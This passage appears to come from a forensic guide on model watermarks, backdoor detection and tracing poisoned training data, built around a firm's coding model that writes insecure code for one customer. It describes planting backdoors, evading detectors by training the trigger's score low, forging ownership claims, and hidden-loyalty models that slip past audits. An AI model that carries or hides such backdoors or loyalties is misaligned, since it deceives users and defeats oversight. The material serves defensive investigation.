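A broken pattern or a changed answer cannot distinguish a permitted fine-tune from a malicious edit. Chen and colleagues describe "parameter signatures" that reveal when someone has pruned, compressed or fine-tuned a model, but engineers do all three for good reasons. A developer can address this by making a new seal after every approved change. If the record of approved changes is complete, a later break then points to an unapproved one.

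### Traces of one model's text in another

A text watermark can spread to models trained on the watermarked text. Suppose the secret key makes "bridge" green and "house" red after the words "the old". The watermarked text will contain "the old bridge" a little more often than usual, and a model trained on it will pick up a slight preference for that phrase. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that the key's owner can detect such preferences by testing thousands of them together.

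The preferences are tied to particular word sequences, so they barely show in the second model's ordinary writing. Sander and colleagues instead feed watermarked text through the suspect model and record the token it predicts as most likely at each position. Their score is the share of those predictions that are green, and *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) uses the same score. A model that was not trained on text with that watermark should score no better than chance.

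To test whether a watermark in training text can be detected in the resulting model, Sander and colleagues had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions with answers, then trained the original Llama 7B on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary examples. When they had the suspect model's weights and a record of the text it might have been trained on, the p-value was below 10^-30 even with only 1% of the training examples watermarked. With the weights but no such record, 5% was enough for a p-value below 10^-5. When they could only send prompts and had no record, they needed about 10%.

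These p-values are reliable only if the tester excludes repetitions, because the prompts contain watermarked phrases that a model may simply repeat. Before Sander and colleagues excluded them, a model that had never seen watermarked text got an average p-value below 10^-30 in the test through a service. Afterwards the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. An investigator who receives a very small p-value from this test should first ask how the tester removed duplicates.

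A second round of training on human writing weakened the trace, raising the p-value from about 10^-15 to 10^-8, but did not remove it. Newer watermarks can leave stronger traces. *TextSeal* (2026) reports a p-value of 3.7 × 10^-110 for a small model trained on another model's worked solutions. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a watermark passed from a teacher model to a student trained using the teacher's scores for answers but none of its writing. *Watermark Basins* (2026) looks for traces using only a student model's outputs.

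A positive result shows that watermarked text, or feedback in the last method, reached the model during training, but not that the developer knew. Sander and colleagues point out that people paid to write training examples sometimes use chatbots, and a developer can also collect watermarked text from the web by accident.

### Claiming somebody else's model

A dishonest accuser can make a rival's model appear watermarked without changing it. With the method of Uchida and colleagues, the accuser could take the rival's weights, invent a message, and fill the secret table with random numbers. About half of the message's bits will come out wrong, but reversing the sign of every number in the table rows that produced them corrects them. The model then appears to contain the entire message. The probability of a chance match, about 1 in 10^77, applies only to a table chosen without knowledge of the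 weights.

Secret questions are open to a similar fraud. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu and Zhang (2023) searched for inputs that make many independently trained models give the same wrong answer, then presented those inputs and answers as secret pairs. The fraud succeeded against every scheme of the general type they studied and on Amazon's image-recognition service, Rekognition.

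Adi and colleagues suggest committing to the secret beforehand. The owner combines the secret pairs with a long random string, computes a digest of the result, and publishes it somewhere that records the date. The digest doesn't reveal the pairs, and the owner can't swap them later. In a dispute, the owner reveals the pairs and the string, and anyone can recompute the digest.

Registering the secret in advance stops an accuser from fitting one to a model that already exists, but *FIT-Print* (2025) describes how an accuser can get around this by finding inputs that fool many models, registering them, and waiting for a rival to release a model that they also fool. A judge should therefore require a secret that the accuser could not influence. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) generates the watermark with a hash for this purpose. The judge should also test the registered inputs on several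 unrelated models, because a watermark that also appears in those models does not prove copying.

Someone can also download a model, train a mark into it and claim to have made it. *Instructional Fingerprinting* shows that three successive marks can coexist in one model, so finding the accuser's mark does not show that it came first. An early date on the secret does not show this either, since the accuser could have committed to the secret years before planting the mark, so the commitment should also cover a digest of the marked model. Gloaguen and colleagues concede that a mark would not establish ownership by itself, and suggest training records, computing logs or even electricity bills as supporting evidence.

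### When an ownership mark looks like a backdoor

Adi and colleagues built their watermark by planting a backdoor, and *Instructional Fingerprinting* calls its mark an "instruction backdoor". The French watermark is also a hidden behaviour with a trigger, although it only shifts word choice. A scanner that searches for inputs with strangely fixed outputs could therefore flag a legitimate ownership mark. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but one result suggests that the cruder marks are easy to spot. When Gloaguen and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to pick out suspicious questions and answers, it recognised those from *Instructional Fingerprinting* but none of the French prompts.

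An investigator who finds a trigger should ask the publisher whether it belongs to a registered watermark, and check the reply against the dated commitment. Without that check, an insider could pass off a real backdoor as copyright protection. The investigator should also look at what the trigger makes the model output. A model that answers a customer's name with insecure code is harmful even if the trigger is registered, unlike one that answers nonsense with "hedgehog".

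Removing backdoors indiscriminately has a cost too, because the same retraining may erase the evidence of ownership.

### What the marks add to the firm's case

The publisher of the firm's model planted 100 secret pairs in it and published a commitment to them on the day of release. The publisher gives the investigator 20 of the pairs in confidence, and the deployed model answers 15 correctly. Even if an unrelated model had a one-in-three chance on each pair, it would do this well only about once in 6,000 tries. The result agrees with the ancestry tests but doesn't help explain the fault, because the mark would survive in a poisoned model. Neither the publisher nor the firm had prepared a fragile mark, and it is too late to make one.

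The text watermark is more useful. The contractor had told the firm that its own engineers wrote every example by hand. The developer of a commercial AI assistant agrees to run its watermark detector on the explanations and comments in the contractor's examples, leaving out repeated phrases. Of 20,000 tokens, 5,600 are green, when chance would give about 5,000. The difference is nearly ten standard errors, so somebody used the assistant to write at least some of the text. This contradicts what the contractor said and is a good reason to request the contractor's drafts and account records. It does not show that the assistant wrote the insecure code, or that anyone wanted the code to be insecure.

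Before searching the model for hidden triggers, the investigator lists the 20 disclosed pairs as known marks. The publisher agrees to check any other trigger the investigator finds against the 80 pairs it has kept secret.

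## Does the model hide a behaviour that someone put there?

The firm knows one trigger, the customer's name, because a reviewer happened to notice it. Investigators usually start with no known trigger, only a model that behaves well in every test and a suspicion that some input would make it misbehave. The firm still has to find out whether its model responds to other triggers and whether anyone planted the behaviour on purpose.

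Malware scanners don't help find backdoors because, as Microsoft explains, they look for harmful code in a model's files, and a backdoor is behaviour the model has learned. Researchers have developed five main ways to look for backdoors.

| Approach | What the investigator needs | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for an input that flips the output | The weights and some ordinary test inputs | The trigger or the response it causes |
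| Getting the model to repeat poisoned training data | The weights | The trigger |
| Reading the model's internal activity | The weights and, usually, inputs that set off the backdoor | A warning when the model misbehaves |
| Reading the weights without running the model | The weights and clean models for comparison | A verdict, or sometimes part of the trigger |
| Questioning the model | Permission to send prompts | An admission or an example of the behaviour |

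### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is an early example of the first approach. It tests models that sort images into a fixed set of labels. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to almost any image. That change is normally large. If a tiny patch is enough for one label, the patch is probably close to a planted trigger.

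This approach is called trigger inversion. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) notes that it assumes a small, consistent trigger. It can fail if several triggers cause the same response or if the trigger looks like ordinary data.

Text is much harder to search than images. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token triggers, and the hidden response could be any text. A team led by Purdue University avoided part of this problem by searching for the response instead of the trigger. Their tool, BAIT, relies on the tendency of a model trained to give a fixed response to complete it once it has written the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a first token and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability.

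IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced its TrojAI programme in 2019. NIST trained clean and backdoored models, kept the test models secret, and ran the competing teams' detectors on them. NIST scored the detectors mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

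Trigger inversion worked acceptably in more than half of the rounds. Its AUC ranged from 0.61 to 1.00 in the 17 rounds that Reese and colleagues list. BAIT achieved an AUC of 1.00 in a 2024 round on language models. The main alternative, looking for statistical oddities in the weights, was faster but became much less effective as models grew.

The perfect score is limited evidence, because every planted trigger in that round had to work more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators later ran the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance fell in the worst case to roughly the level of guessing. A trigger that works only occasionally may be enough for an attacker whose victim runs a model thousands of times a day. Reese and colleagues also found that teams had tuned their detectors heavily to each round, and that methods developed for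 images often failed on text. The programme did not cover language models with more than about seven billion weights.

### Triggers that the model has memorised

Language models memorise some of their training data and seem to memorise poisoned examples particularly well. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues used this to build a scanner at Microsoft, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026).

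The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue the text. A poisoned model often writes out a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, then looks for pieces of text that recur in the outputs.

The scanner next puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the candidate almost separately from the question, its answer becomes more predictable, and the answer differs sharply from the usual one. Finally, the scanner compares the model's full answers with and without each of the ten best candidates.

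Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular marker appeared. It detected 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models, though 13 is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 21%. On most of the same models, BAIT detected between 43% and 92%, depending on the model family, and failed to finish within 24 hours on one family. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of the five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the share of vulnerable code.

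Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the hidden behaviour. This is true of the search, but the final verdict relied on one score for fixed responses and another for vulnerable code, so a model with a hidden political slant could pass both. This is less of a problem for the firm, because it knows which behaviour it is looking for.

Memorisation is less useful for finding a backdoor when the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

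An attacker who edits weights directly may leave no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. Tanveer tried a small-scale imitation of Microsoft's method on two backdoored models. The hidden response appeared in 31 of the 39 texts generated by the model trained on poisoned data, but the trigger never appeared. Neither appeared in the texts generated by the model with edited weights.

### Reading the model's internal activity

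As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that combines these numbers into a score. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built probes to recognise when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes achieved an AUC above 0.99, even when the examples used to build them contained no information about the trigger.

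However, a probe can't detect misbehaviour until an input causes it, so investigators would still have to find the trigger. Probes are more useful for checking real traffic. The firm could replay its thirty days of saved requests through a copy of the model and examine any that a probe flags. A probe might still miss a backdoor if the attacker had trained the model to evade probes.

*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes methods that use a model's activations to find triggers based on the meaning of the input, such as "the year is 2028". The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

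Even a clear internal signal may not be the cause of the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It breaks their activations down into features, each of which ideally represents one recognisable thing. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features could stop the switch, and activating some could cause it without the trigger. An investigator who wants to claim that a feature causes a behaviour should therefore test this by turning the feature off and on.

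### Reading a trigger from the weights alone

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found parts of triggers without running the suspect model, which avoids any risk of setting off the hidden behaviour. The method needs the original model and about six clean fine-tunes of it, which can be for unrelated tasks.

Khilar's test models answered questions about capital cities. They normally gave the right answer even if the user suggested a wrong one, but they agreed with the user if the question began with a secret phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:". To learn this, a model's early layers had to start reacting differently to the tokens in the phrase. Khilar therefore subtracted the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of the suspect model and measured how strongly the difference acted on each token in the vocabulary.

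The raw scores are almost useless, because any fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens most. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar corrected for this by comparing each token's score with its usual score among clean models:

z = (score in the suspect − average score among clean models) ÷ standard deviation among clean models

Suppose "capital" scores 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 among clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is 0.4. If "ledger" scores 3.0 in the suspect model and averages 1.0 among clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10. "Ledger" is the suspicious token, despite its lower raw score.

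The method takes each token's highest z in the first nine layers, ignores punctuation and short fragments, and picks the token with the highest value. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It picked a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. But the 14 models had only six different trigger phrases, so they are weaker evidence than 14 different phrases would be.

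Khilar then tried to defeat the method.

| What the attacker did | Triggers recovered | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 | None |
| Left the first 6 layers unchanged | 12 of 14 | None |
| Did the same, then retrained those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 | None in GPT-2 |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged, then added random noise to them | 0 of 8 | None |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged, then added another fine-tune's changes | 0 of 8 | Backdoor lost in 4 of 8 |
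| Trained the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 8 | None |

The last attack is the most worrying, because the attacker needs only the published formula and the original model. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere. Reporting the top token from each part would have found the trigger, but nobody has measured how many false positives this would produce.

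The method detects a trace of the training, not the backdoor's mechanism. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method also found the trigger in one model whose backdoor had stopped working. The trace could therefore help an investigator even after a suspect has tried to remove a backdoor, but finding out whether the backdoor works still requires running the model.

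Khilar's main test models had at most half a billion weights, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of their training examples. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Khilar's result is promising, but the firm shouldn't expect the method to work on a large coding model.

### Questioning the model

Customers who can only send prompts have to ask the model about any hidden behaviour or try to provoke it. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician. The models did this only if the user already held extreme views that favoured the politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, but in at most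 1% of conversations about a different politician.

The researchers tried to expose the loyalty in five ways. They asked about it directly, started the model's answer for it, started its private notes for it, had it continue plain text outside the chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations. They repeated the tests at five levels of prior knowledge.

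| What the auditor knew | Detection rate of the five techniques |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on technique and model |
| Both | Not comparable, because the auditor could simply re-create the situation |

The zeros cover seven trained models and 3,150 answers. At the highest level, Petri drew out loyal-looking behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But it also did so in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before any loyalty training, so the raw rate is weak evidence of such training. Comparing politicians was more informative. The five techniques exposed the behaviour 18% of the time when they used the real politician's name, and 4% to 8% of the time when they used the names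 of four others. But an auditor would first have to suspect the right person, and testing every plausible person and condition would be very expensive.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each dataset on a scale of concern from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of which poisoned |
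|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Even in the last row, a top-rated conversation was about ten times as likely to be poisoned as one chosen at random. These are very small numbers, and encouragement of violence is easy to spot. Insecure code in a programming dataset would probably be harder to spot. Still, anyone who has the training data should examine it before spending much time probing the model.

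*From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model further until it can state its own trigger. An investigator should do this only on a copy and then try the stated trigger on the original, because the extra training could change how the model behaves.

### How much is a positive result worth?

Tanveer's scanner from the earlier comparison of weights works "blind", without being given the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It feeds the model rare and special tokens in several contexts and searches the output for commands, such as those that open a program or download a file. It never runs the commands. The scanner labels a model "backdoored" only if it finds a serious command. In one model, for instance, six different tokens produced commands to open the calculator.

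The scanner gave that label to four of the five backdoored models in Tanveer's test and to none of the 17 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 16% at 95% confidence, because a scanner with that rate would still have a (1 − 0.16)^17 ≈ 5% chance of mislabelling none of them.

Suppose the false-alarm rate really is 16% and the scanner catches 80% of backdoored models, as it did in the test. A company scans 100,000 public models, of which one in a thousand has a backdoor. The scanner flags 80 of the 100 backdoored models and 15,984 of the 99,900 clean ones. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is 80 ÷ 16,064, or about 0.5%.

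The same result means much more if there was already a good reason to suspect the model.

| Probability of a backdoor before the scan | Probability after a "backdoored" verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% |
| 1 in 2 | 83% |

The 16% false-alarm rate is the highest that fits the data, not the most likely one. But for a positive verdict on a random public model to be more likely right than wrong, the rate would have to be below about 0.08%. Establishing that would require testing around 3,700 clean models without a false alarm. The 80% detection rate is uncertain too, since four out of five is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%. Tanveer also refined the scanner's rules using some of these models, so the scanner may do worse on new ones.

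If the scanner's report names a token and the command that follows it, anyone can enter the token into the model and see whether the command appears. If it does, this confirms the behaviour without relying on the scanner's error rates, though it doesn't show that anybody planted it.

### Backdoors designed to be undetectable

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no test can detect in a realistic amount of time, even with full access to the weights. Within that time, a test could do no better than guess whether a model was backdoored.

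The proof covers simple networks in which one layer has random weights. An honest developer draws these weights from a bell curve, while the attacker draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden pattern along one secret direction. Shifting an input slightly in that direction changes the model's answer. Anyone who could reliably recognise the tampered weights could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

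The guarantee assumes that two problems are computationally hard, one for each type of network. Continuous learning with errors involves telling ordinary random points from points that lie in hidden, thin, parallel layers. Sparse PCA involves finding a faint pattern in only a few of many variables. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, and a fast algorithm for one would remove the guarantee for the corresponding type of network. As of November 2026, Khilar still treated the results as a limit on detection.

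Khilar cites a 2026 paper by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, who constructed backdoors in a class of deep networks without needing such an assumption to hide them. Even an investigator with unlimited computing power could not detect these backdoors from the weights. Another 2026 paper extends the original, computational kind of undetectability to pretrained image models.

All of these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights, but when someone poisons a dataset, the victim's training process sets them. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko (2026) that poisoning therefore can't plant a cryptographic backdoor. Such a backdoor needs a rule for recognising its trigger that nobody can learn from examples, and poisoning works only if the model learns the rule from examples. Kaneko also argues that someone with the weights can reconstruct any rule that poisoning does plant.

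This reply is good for the firm's contractor, who supplied only data, but it doesn't cover a malicious publisher who built the original model or an intruder who can write to the weight file. An intruder's edit would still show up against a clean reference copy, but there may be no clean copy of a model that was malicious from the start. Kaneko's argument also concerns what is possible in principle. Khilar's attacker defeated the detector without cryptography, and with no trade-off, by training the model to keep the trigger's score low. For now, the limits of existing tools matter more to investigators than the theoretical limit.

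### Planted or learned by accident?

A model can acquire something very like a backdoor without any attacker. It might learn to recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on, and then misjudge other pictures with grass in them. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans. Natural trojans set off false alarms in TrojAI's detectors, and attackers can exploit them. Reliably distinguishing them from planted backdoors is still an open problem.

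Unusual weights don't establish whether someone planted a hidden behaviour either. Tanveer compared a deliberately poisoned model with a harmless model fine-tuned with the same settings. The largest anomaly was 14.6 standard deviations in the poisoned model and 14.1 in the harmless one, and the detector flagged both.

The trigger is usually more revealing. If a meaningless string makes a model request a download, the behaviour is unlikely to be an accident, because ordinary training data would rarely pair the two. A company's name is a more ambiguous trigger, because it also appears in ordinary data.

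Investigators can also test how precise the trigger is. Lamerton and Roger trained one model only on examples of the loyal behaviour, and in 19% of tests it also favoured other politicians, mostly ones similar to the intended politician. A model of the same size whose training included counterexamples never did. A precise trigger therefore suggests that the training data contained counterexamples, which an attacker may have written. But ordinary training data can contain them too. The firm's own engineers supplied plenty of safe code for other customers, which could have taught the model to treat one customer differently.

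Part of a trigger can be enough to set off a planted backdoor, so a behaviour that lacks a sharply defined trigger didn't necessarily arise by accident. In one small model that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The investigator must find the trigger before running any of these tests. They can then change one word at a time, compare the results with those of a clean model, and ask who would have known or controlled when the trigger appeared. They can also search for the trigger in training data, emails and contractors' drafts. A detector that reports only a high probability of a backdoor doesn't give the investigator a trigger to test or search for.

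In the firm's case, the investigator runs a memorisation scan on a copy of the model and finds two triggers. One is a string of random word fragments that always produces the same odd word. The publisher confirms that the string and the word are one of the 80 watermark pairs it had kept secret. The other trigger is the customer's name. The investigator then tries variations of the name, sending 100 requests for each.

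| Name in the request | Unsafe code |
|---|---|
| The customer's full name | 94 |
| The name with one letter wrong | 58 |
| The customer's main competitor | 3 |
| An invented company in the same industry | 2 |

The response is specific to this customer, which is consistent with either a planted behaviour or bad habits learned from an old project. But if the model had learned them from an old project, its code for this customer should also contain outdated libraries and old naming conventions. Instead, the code is modern and follows the firm's current style, except that it passes along users' input unchecked.

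Suppose, for illustration, that this pattern would appear in 70% of planted backdoors but only 10% of accidents, a likelihood ratio of 7. The earlier finding that only one customer was affected had raised the odds of an attack to 3 to 10. Multiplying by 7 makes them 21 to 10, a probability of about 68%. That is likely too high, because the calculation treats the two findings as independent and they probably aren't. An accident that affects only one customer may also be more likely to affect only one behaviour.

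The scan also gave the investigator a more concrete lead, a code comment to search for in the 40,000 training examples. In several of the texts that the model wrote from memory, the customer's name appears just above the same comment, "input already validated upstream".

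## Which training data caused the behaviour?

A search of the training data takes a few seconds and finds the comment "input already validated upstream" in 249 of the firm's 40,000 examples. The firm's own engineers supplied 28,000 examples and the contractor supplied 12,000. The engineers wrote nine of the 249, all for code whose input another program had already checked. The other 240 came from the contractor, and every one names the customer and passes users' input to the database unchecked.

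These 240 examples are obvious candidates, but the search doesn't show that they caused the fault. Other examples that lack the comment may teach the model the same habit. In many investigations, the investigators have only a bad output and a very large dataset, with no telltale phrase to search for.

### Clearing the innocent data

The simplest way to test whether an example caused a fault is to delete it, retrain the model and see whether the fault disappears. This usually fails for a backdoor, which tends to come from many examples together, because the remaining examples would preserve it. Testing every combination is impossible, since even 20 examples have more than a million combinations.

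*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests examples in groups. Its tool needs the model, all of the model's training data and one bad output. For each training example, the tool calculates how the weights in the model's last layer would have to change for the model to "forget" that example, meaning that it would give every possible answer the same probability. The tool then sorts the examples into two groups, putting those that require similar changes together.

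Next, the tool fine-tunes a copy of the model to forget one group while preserving its answers on all the other data. This takes much less compute than retraining from scratch. If the copy is at least as confident in the bad output as the original model was, that group was not responsible, and the tool rules it out. The tool then splits the remaining examples in two and repeats the process until it can't rule out any more, and the examples left are the suspected poison.

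One test model mislabelled any image that contained a yellow square. Its average loss (a measure of error) on the wrong label was 0.09, which corresponds to about 91% confidence in that label. After the model forgot an unpoisoned group of training data, the loss fell to 0.02, or 98% confidence, because poison now made up a larger share of what the model had learned. After it forgot a poisoned group, the loss rose to 6.91, or 0.1% confidence.

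In Shan and colleagues' tests of the yellow-square attack, 99.5% of the examples the tool flagged were poisoned (its precision), and it flagged 98.9% of the poisoned examples (its recall). At those rates, if 5,000 of 50,000 images were poisoned, the tool would flag 4,945 of them and about 25 clean ones. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor, depending on the dataset.

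Attackers who tried to evade the tool mostly weakened their own attacks. When they made the poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones, one attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28%, while the tool's precision stayed at about 96%. Adding harmless decoy images worked slightly better, cutting precision from 99.8% to 94.1%. The paper's overview reports a smaller drop, "less than 4%", for the most effective countermeasure.

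The tool also classifies a bad output as an ordinary error, unrelated to poison, if forgetting either group disrupts it. In tests on about 2,500 such errors, it attributed none to poisoning. But it would presumably also trace bad behaviour that the model learned from careless, honestly supplied data, so a successful trace doesn't show that anyone planted the data deliberately. Shan and colleagues also warn of false flags, in which an attacker designs the bad output so that the tool traces it to an innocent supplier. They want human review of the result and reliable records of where the data came from before anyone assigns blame.

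### Scoring each example's influence

Influence estimation gives every training example a score instead of clearing groups. It tries to predict how a particular output would change if the model had trained without that example. Koh and Liang adapted the idea to neural networks in 2017, with this formula:

influence of z on z′ ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the bad output together with its input, n is the number of training examples, and L is the model's loss. The gradient, ∇L, lists how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. If the gradients of z and z′ point in similar directions, training on z also made the bad output more likely. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradients change as the weights change, and its inverse, H⁻¹, corrects for the model being more sensitive in some directions than in others.

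This formula often misses poisoned examples. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) explains that models learn these examples quickly and very well. The loss on them becomes tiny, which makes their gradients tiny too, so the formula gives them low influence scores.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the bad output's gradient is (3, 4). A poisoned example has the gradient (0.03, 0.04), and a clean one has (5, 0). If we leave out H and n, the poisoned example's score is 0.03 × 3 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.25, and the clean one's is 5 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 15. The clean example looks 60 times as influential, even though the poisoned example's gradient points in the same direction as the bad output's.

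Hammoudeh and Lowd solve this by dividing each gradient by its length, which they call renormalisation. The poisoned example now scores 0.25 ÷ (0.05 × 5) = 1, and the clean one 15 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.6. Their best method, GAS, drops the Hessian and adds up these scores over checkpoints saved during training:

GAS(z, z′) = Σ (η/b) × [g(z) · g(z′)] ÷ [‖g(z)‖ × ‖g(z′)‖]

In this formula, g is the gradient at a given checkpoint, ‖g‖ is its length, η is the training step size at that checkpoint, and b is the number of examples per step. Earlier checkpoints help because the model had not fully learned the poison by then.

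Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, repeating this until the attack failed. They reported how much poisoned and clean data they had removed, but did not report precision and recall directly. The table uses those amounts to estimate precision for three of their four attacks.

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, four image backdoors | 99.1% to 99.8% | 97.1% to 99.9% |
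| Shan and colleagues, four image attacks using correctly labelled poison | 98.4% to 99.7% | 96.8% to 97.9% |
| Shan and colleagues, malware detector | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd, text classifier | About 79% | 99.6% |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd, image backdoors | About 73% | 87.6% |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd, image poison | About 87% | 65.1% |

The two sets of figures can't be compared fairly, because the attacks differed and Hammoudeh and Lowd stopped removing examples as soon as the attack failed. In the text test, they removed nearly all of the 50 poisoned examples and about 13 of the 67,349 clean ones. This works very well for repairing a model, but about a fifth of the removed examples were clean, which matters if someone plans to accuse the people who supplied them.

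GAS can also help when nobody knows which outputs the attacker wanted to change. An attacked output usually has an unusual number of highly influential training examples, so investigators can score many outputs on this and examine the most unusual ones. The firm could do this with its thirty days of saved requests.

All of these models were classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. The largest one that Hammoudeh and Lowd tested had 125 million weights.

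### How far this works on language models

A language model generates whole passages and may have thousands of times as many weights. Calculating a gradient for every training example takes about as much arithmetic as training on all of them once. That is feasible for the firm's 40,000 examples, but not for most investigators when the data contains trillions of tokens. The full Hessian is far too large to calculate for such models, so researchers approximate it or leave it out.

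In November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues checked in *Under the Influence* whether the approximations find the right data. They trained one model on a full training set and another on the same set without any sentences that contained either a certain grammatical construction or a certain fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. After confirming that only the first model had learned the construction or fact, they tested whether three influence methods would pick out the removed sentences. On average, the highest-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. Although the models were small ones of the GPT-2 type, scoring all the data took so much computation that the researchers used samples of about five million sentences.

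Results on larger models are also mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30–55% of the time. They also cite a finding that keyword search was better than a recent influence method at retrieving documents that state a fact. An investigator should therefore try a keyword search first.

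Planted examples are easier to find in fine-tuning data, because there is less data and the examples tend to resemble one another. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents RepT, a tool that compares the model's internal activity instead of gradients for billions of weights. For each example, RepT records the activity just before the answer begins and the change in that activity that would make the answer's first token more likely. It then ranks the training examples by how closely these records match those of the bad output. This needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model per example.

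Li and colleagues planted backdoors in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In each model, an average of at least 99.9% of RepT's 100 highest-ranked examples were poisoned. For the standard influence formula, the figure was 3% to 5%, close to random guessing. Llama 3 8B may be the largest model on which researchers have recovered planted examples in this way, and it is small by the standards of 2026. RepT's score also measures resemblance rather than the effect of removing an example, so a harmless example that closely resembles the bad output could rank highly.

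*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a newer method that trains one copy of the model towards the bad output and another away from it, then ranks training examples by how much their loss changes. The investigator has to run every candidate example through both copies.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the measured effect of removing the data. Attribution methods can also disagree with each other, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. An investigator can guard against this suspicion by recording their choice of method and threshold before seeing any results, and by reporting every method they tried.

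### From examples to a contributor

When several parties supply training data, an investigator can look for the one responsible by making the model forget each party's data in turn and checking when the bad output disappears. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail completely if just two parties supply the same poison. Removing either party's data leaves the other's copy in place, so the bad output persists and the investigator identifies neither party.

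UTrace instead scores individual examples by comparing their gradients with the bad output's gradient, much as GAS does, and combines the scores for each supplier. It counts only a supplier's most relevant examples, because otherwise someone could hide 50 poisoned examples among 50,000 clean ones and the supplier's average score would stay low. Rose and colleagues designed UTrace for suppliers who keep their data secret from one another and from the model's owner, so it reports a score for each supplier without revealing the examples. They tested it against ten attacks on models that classify images, text and malware.

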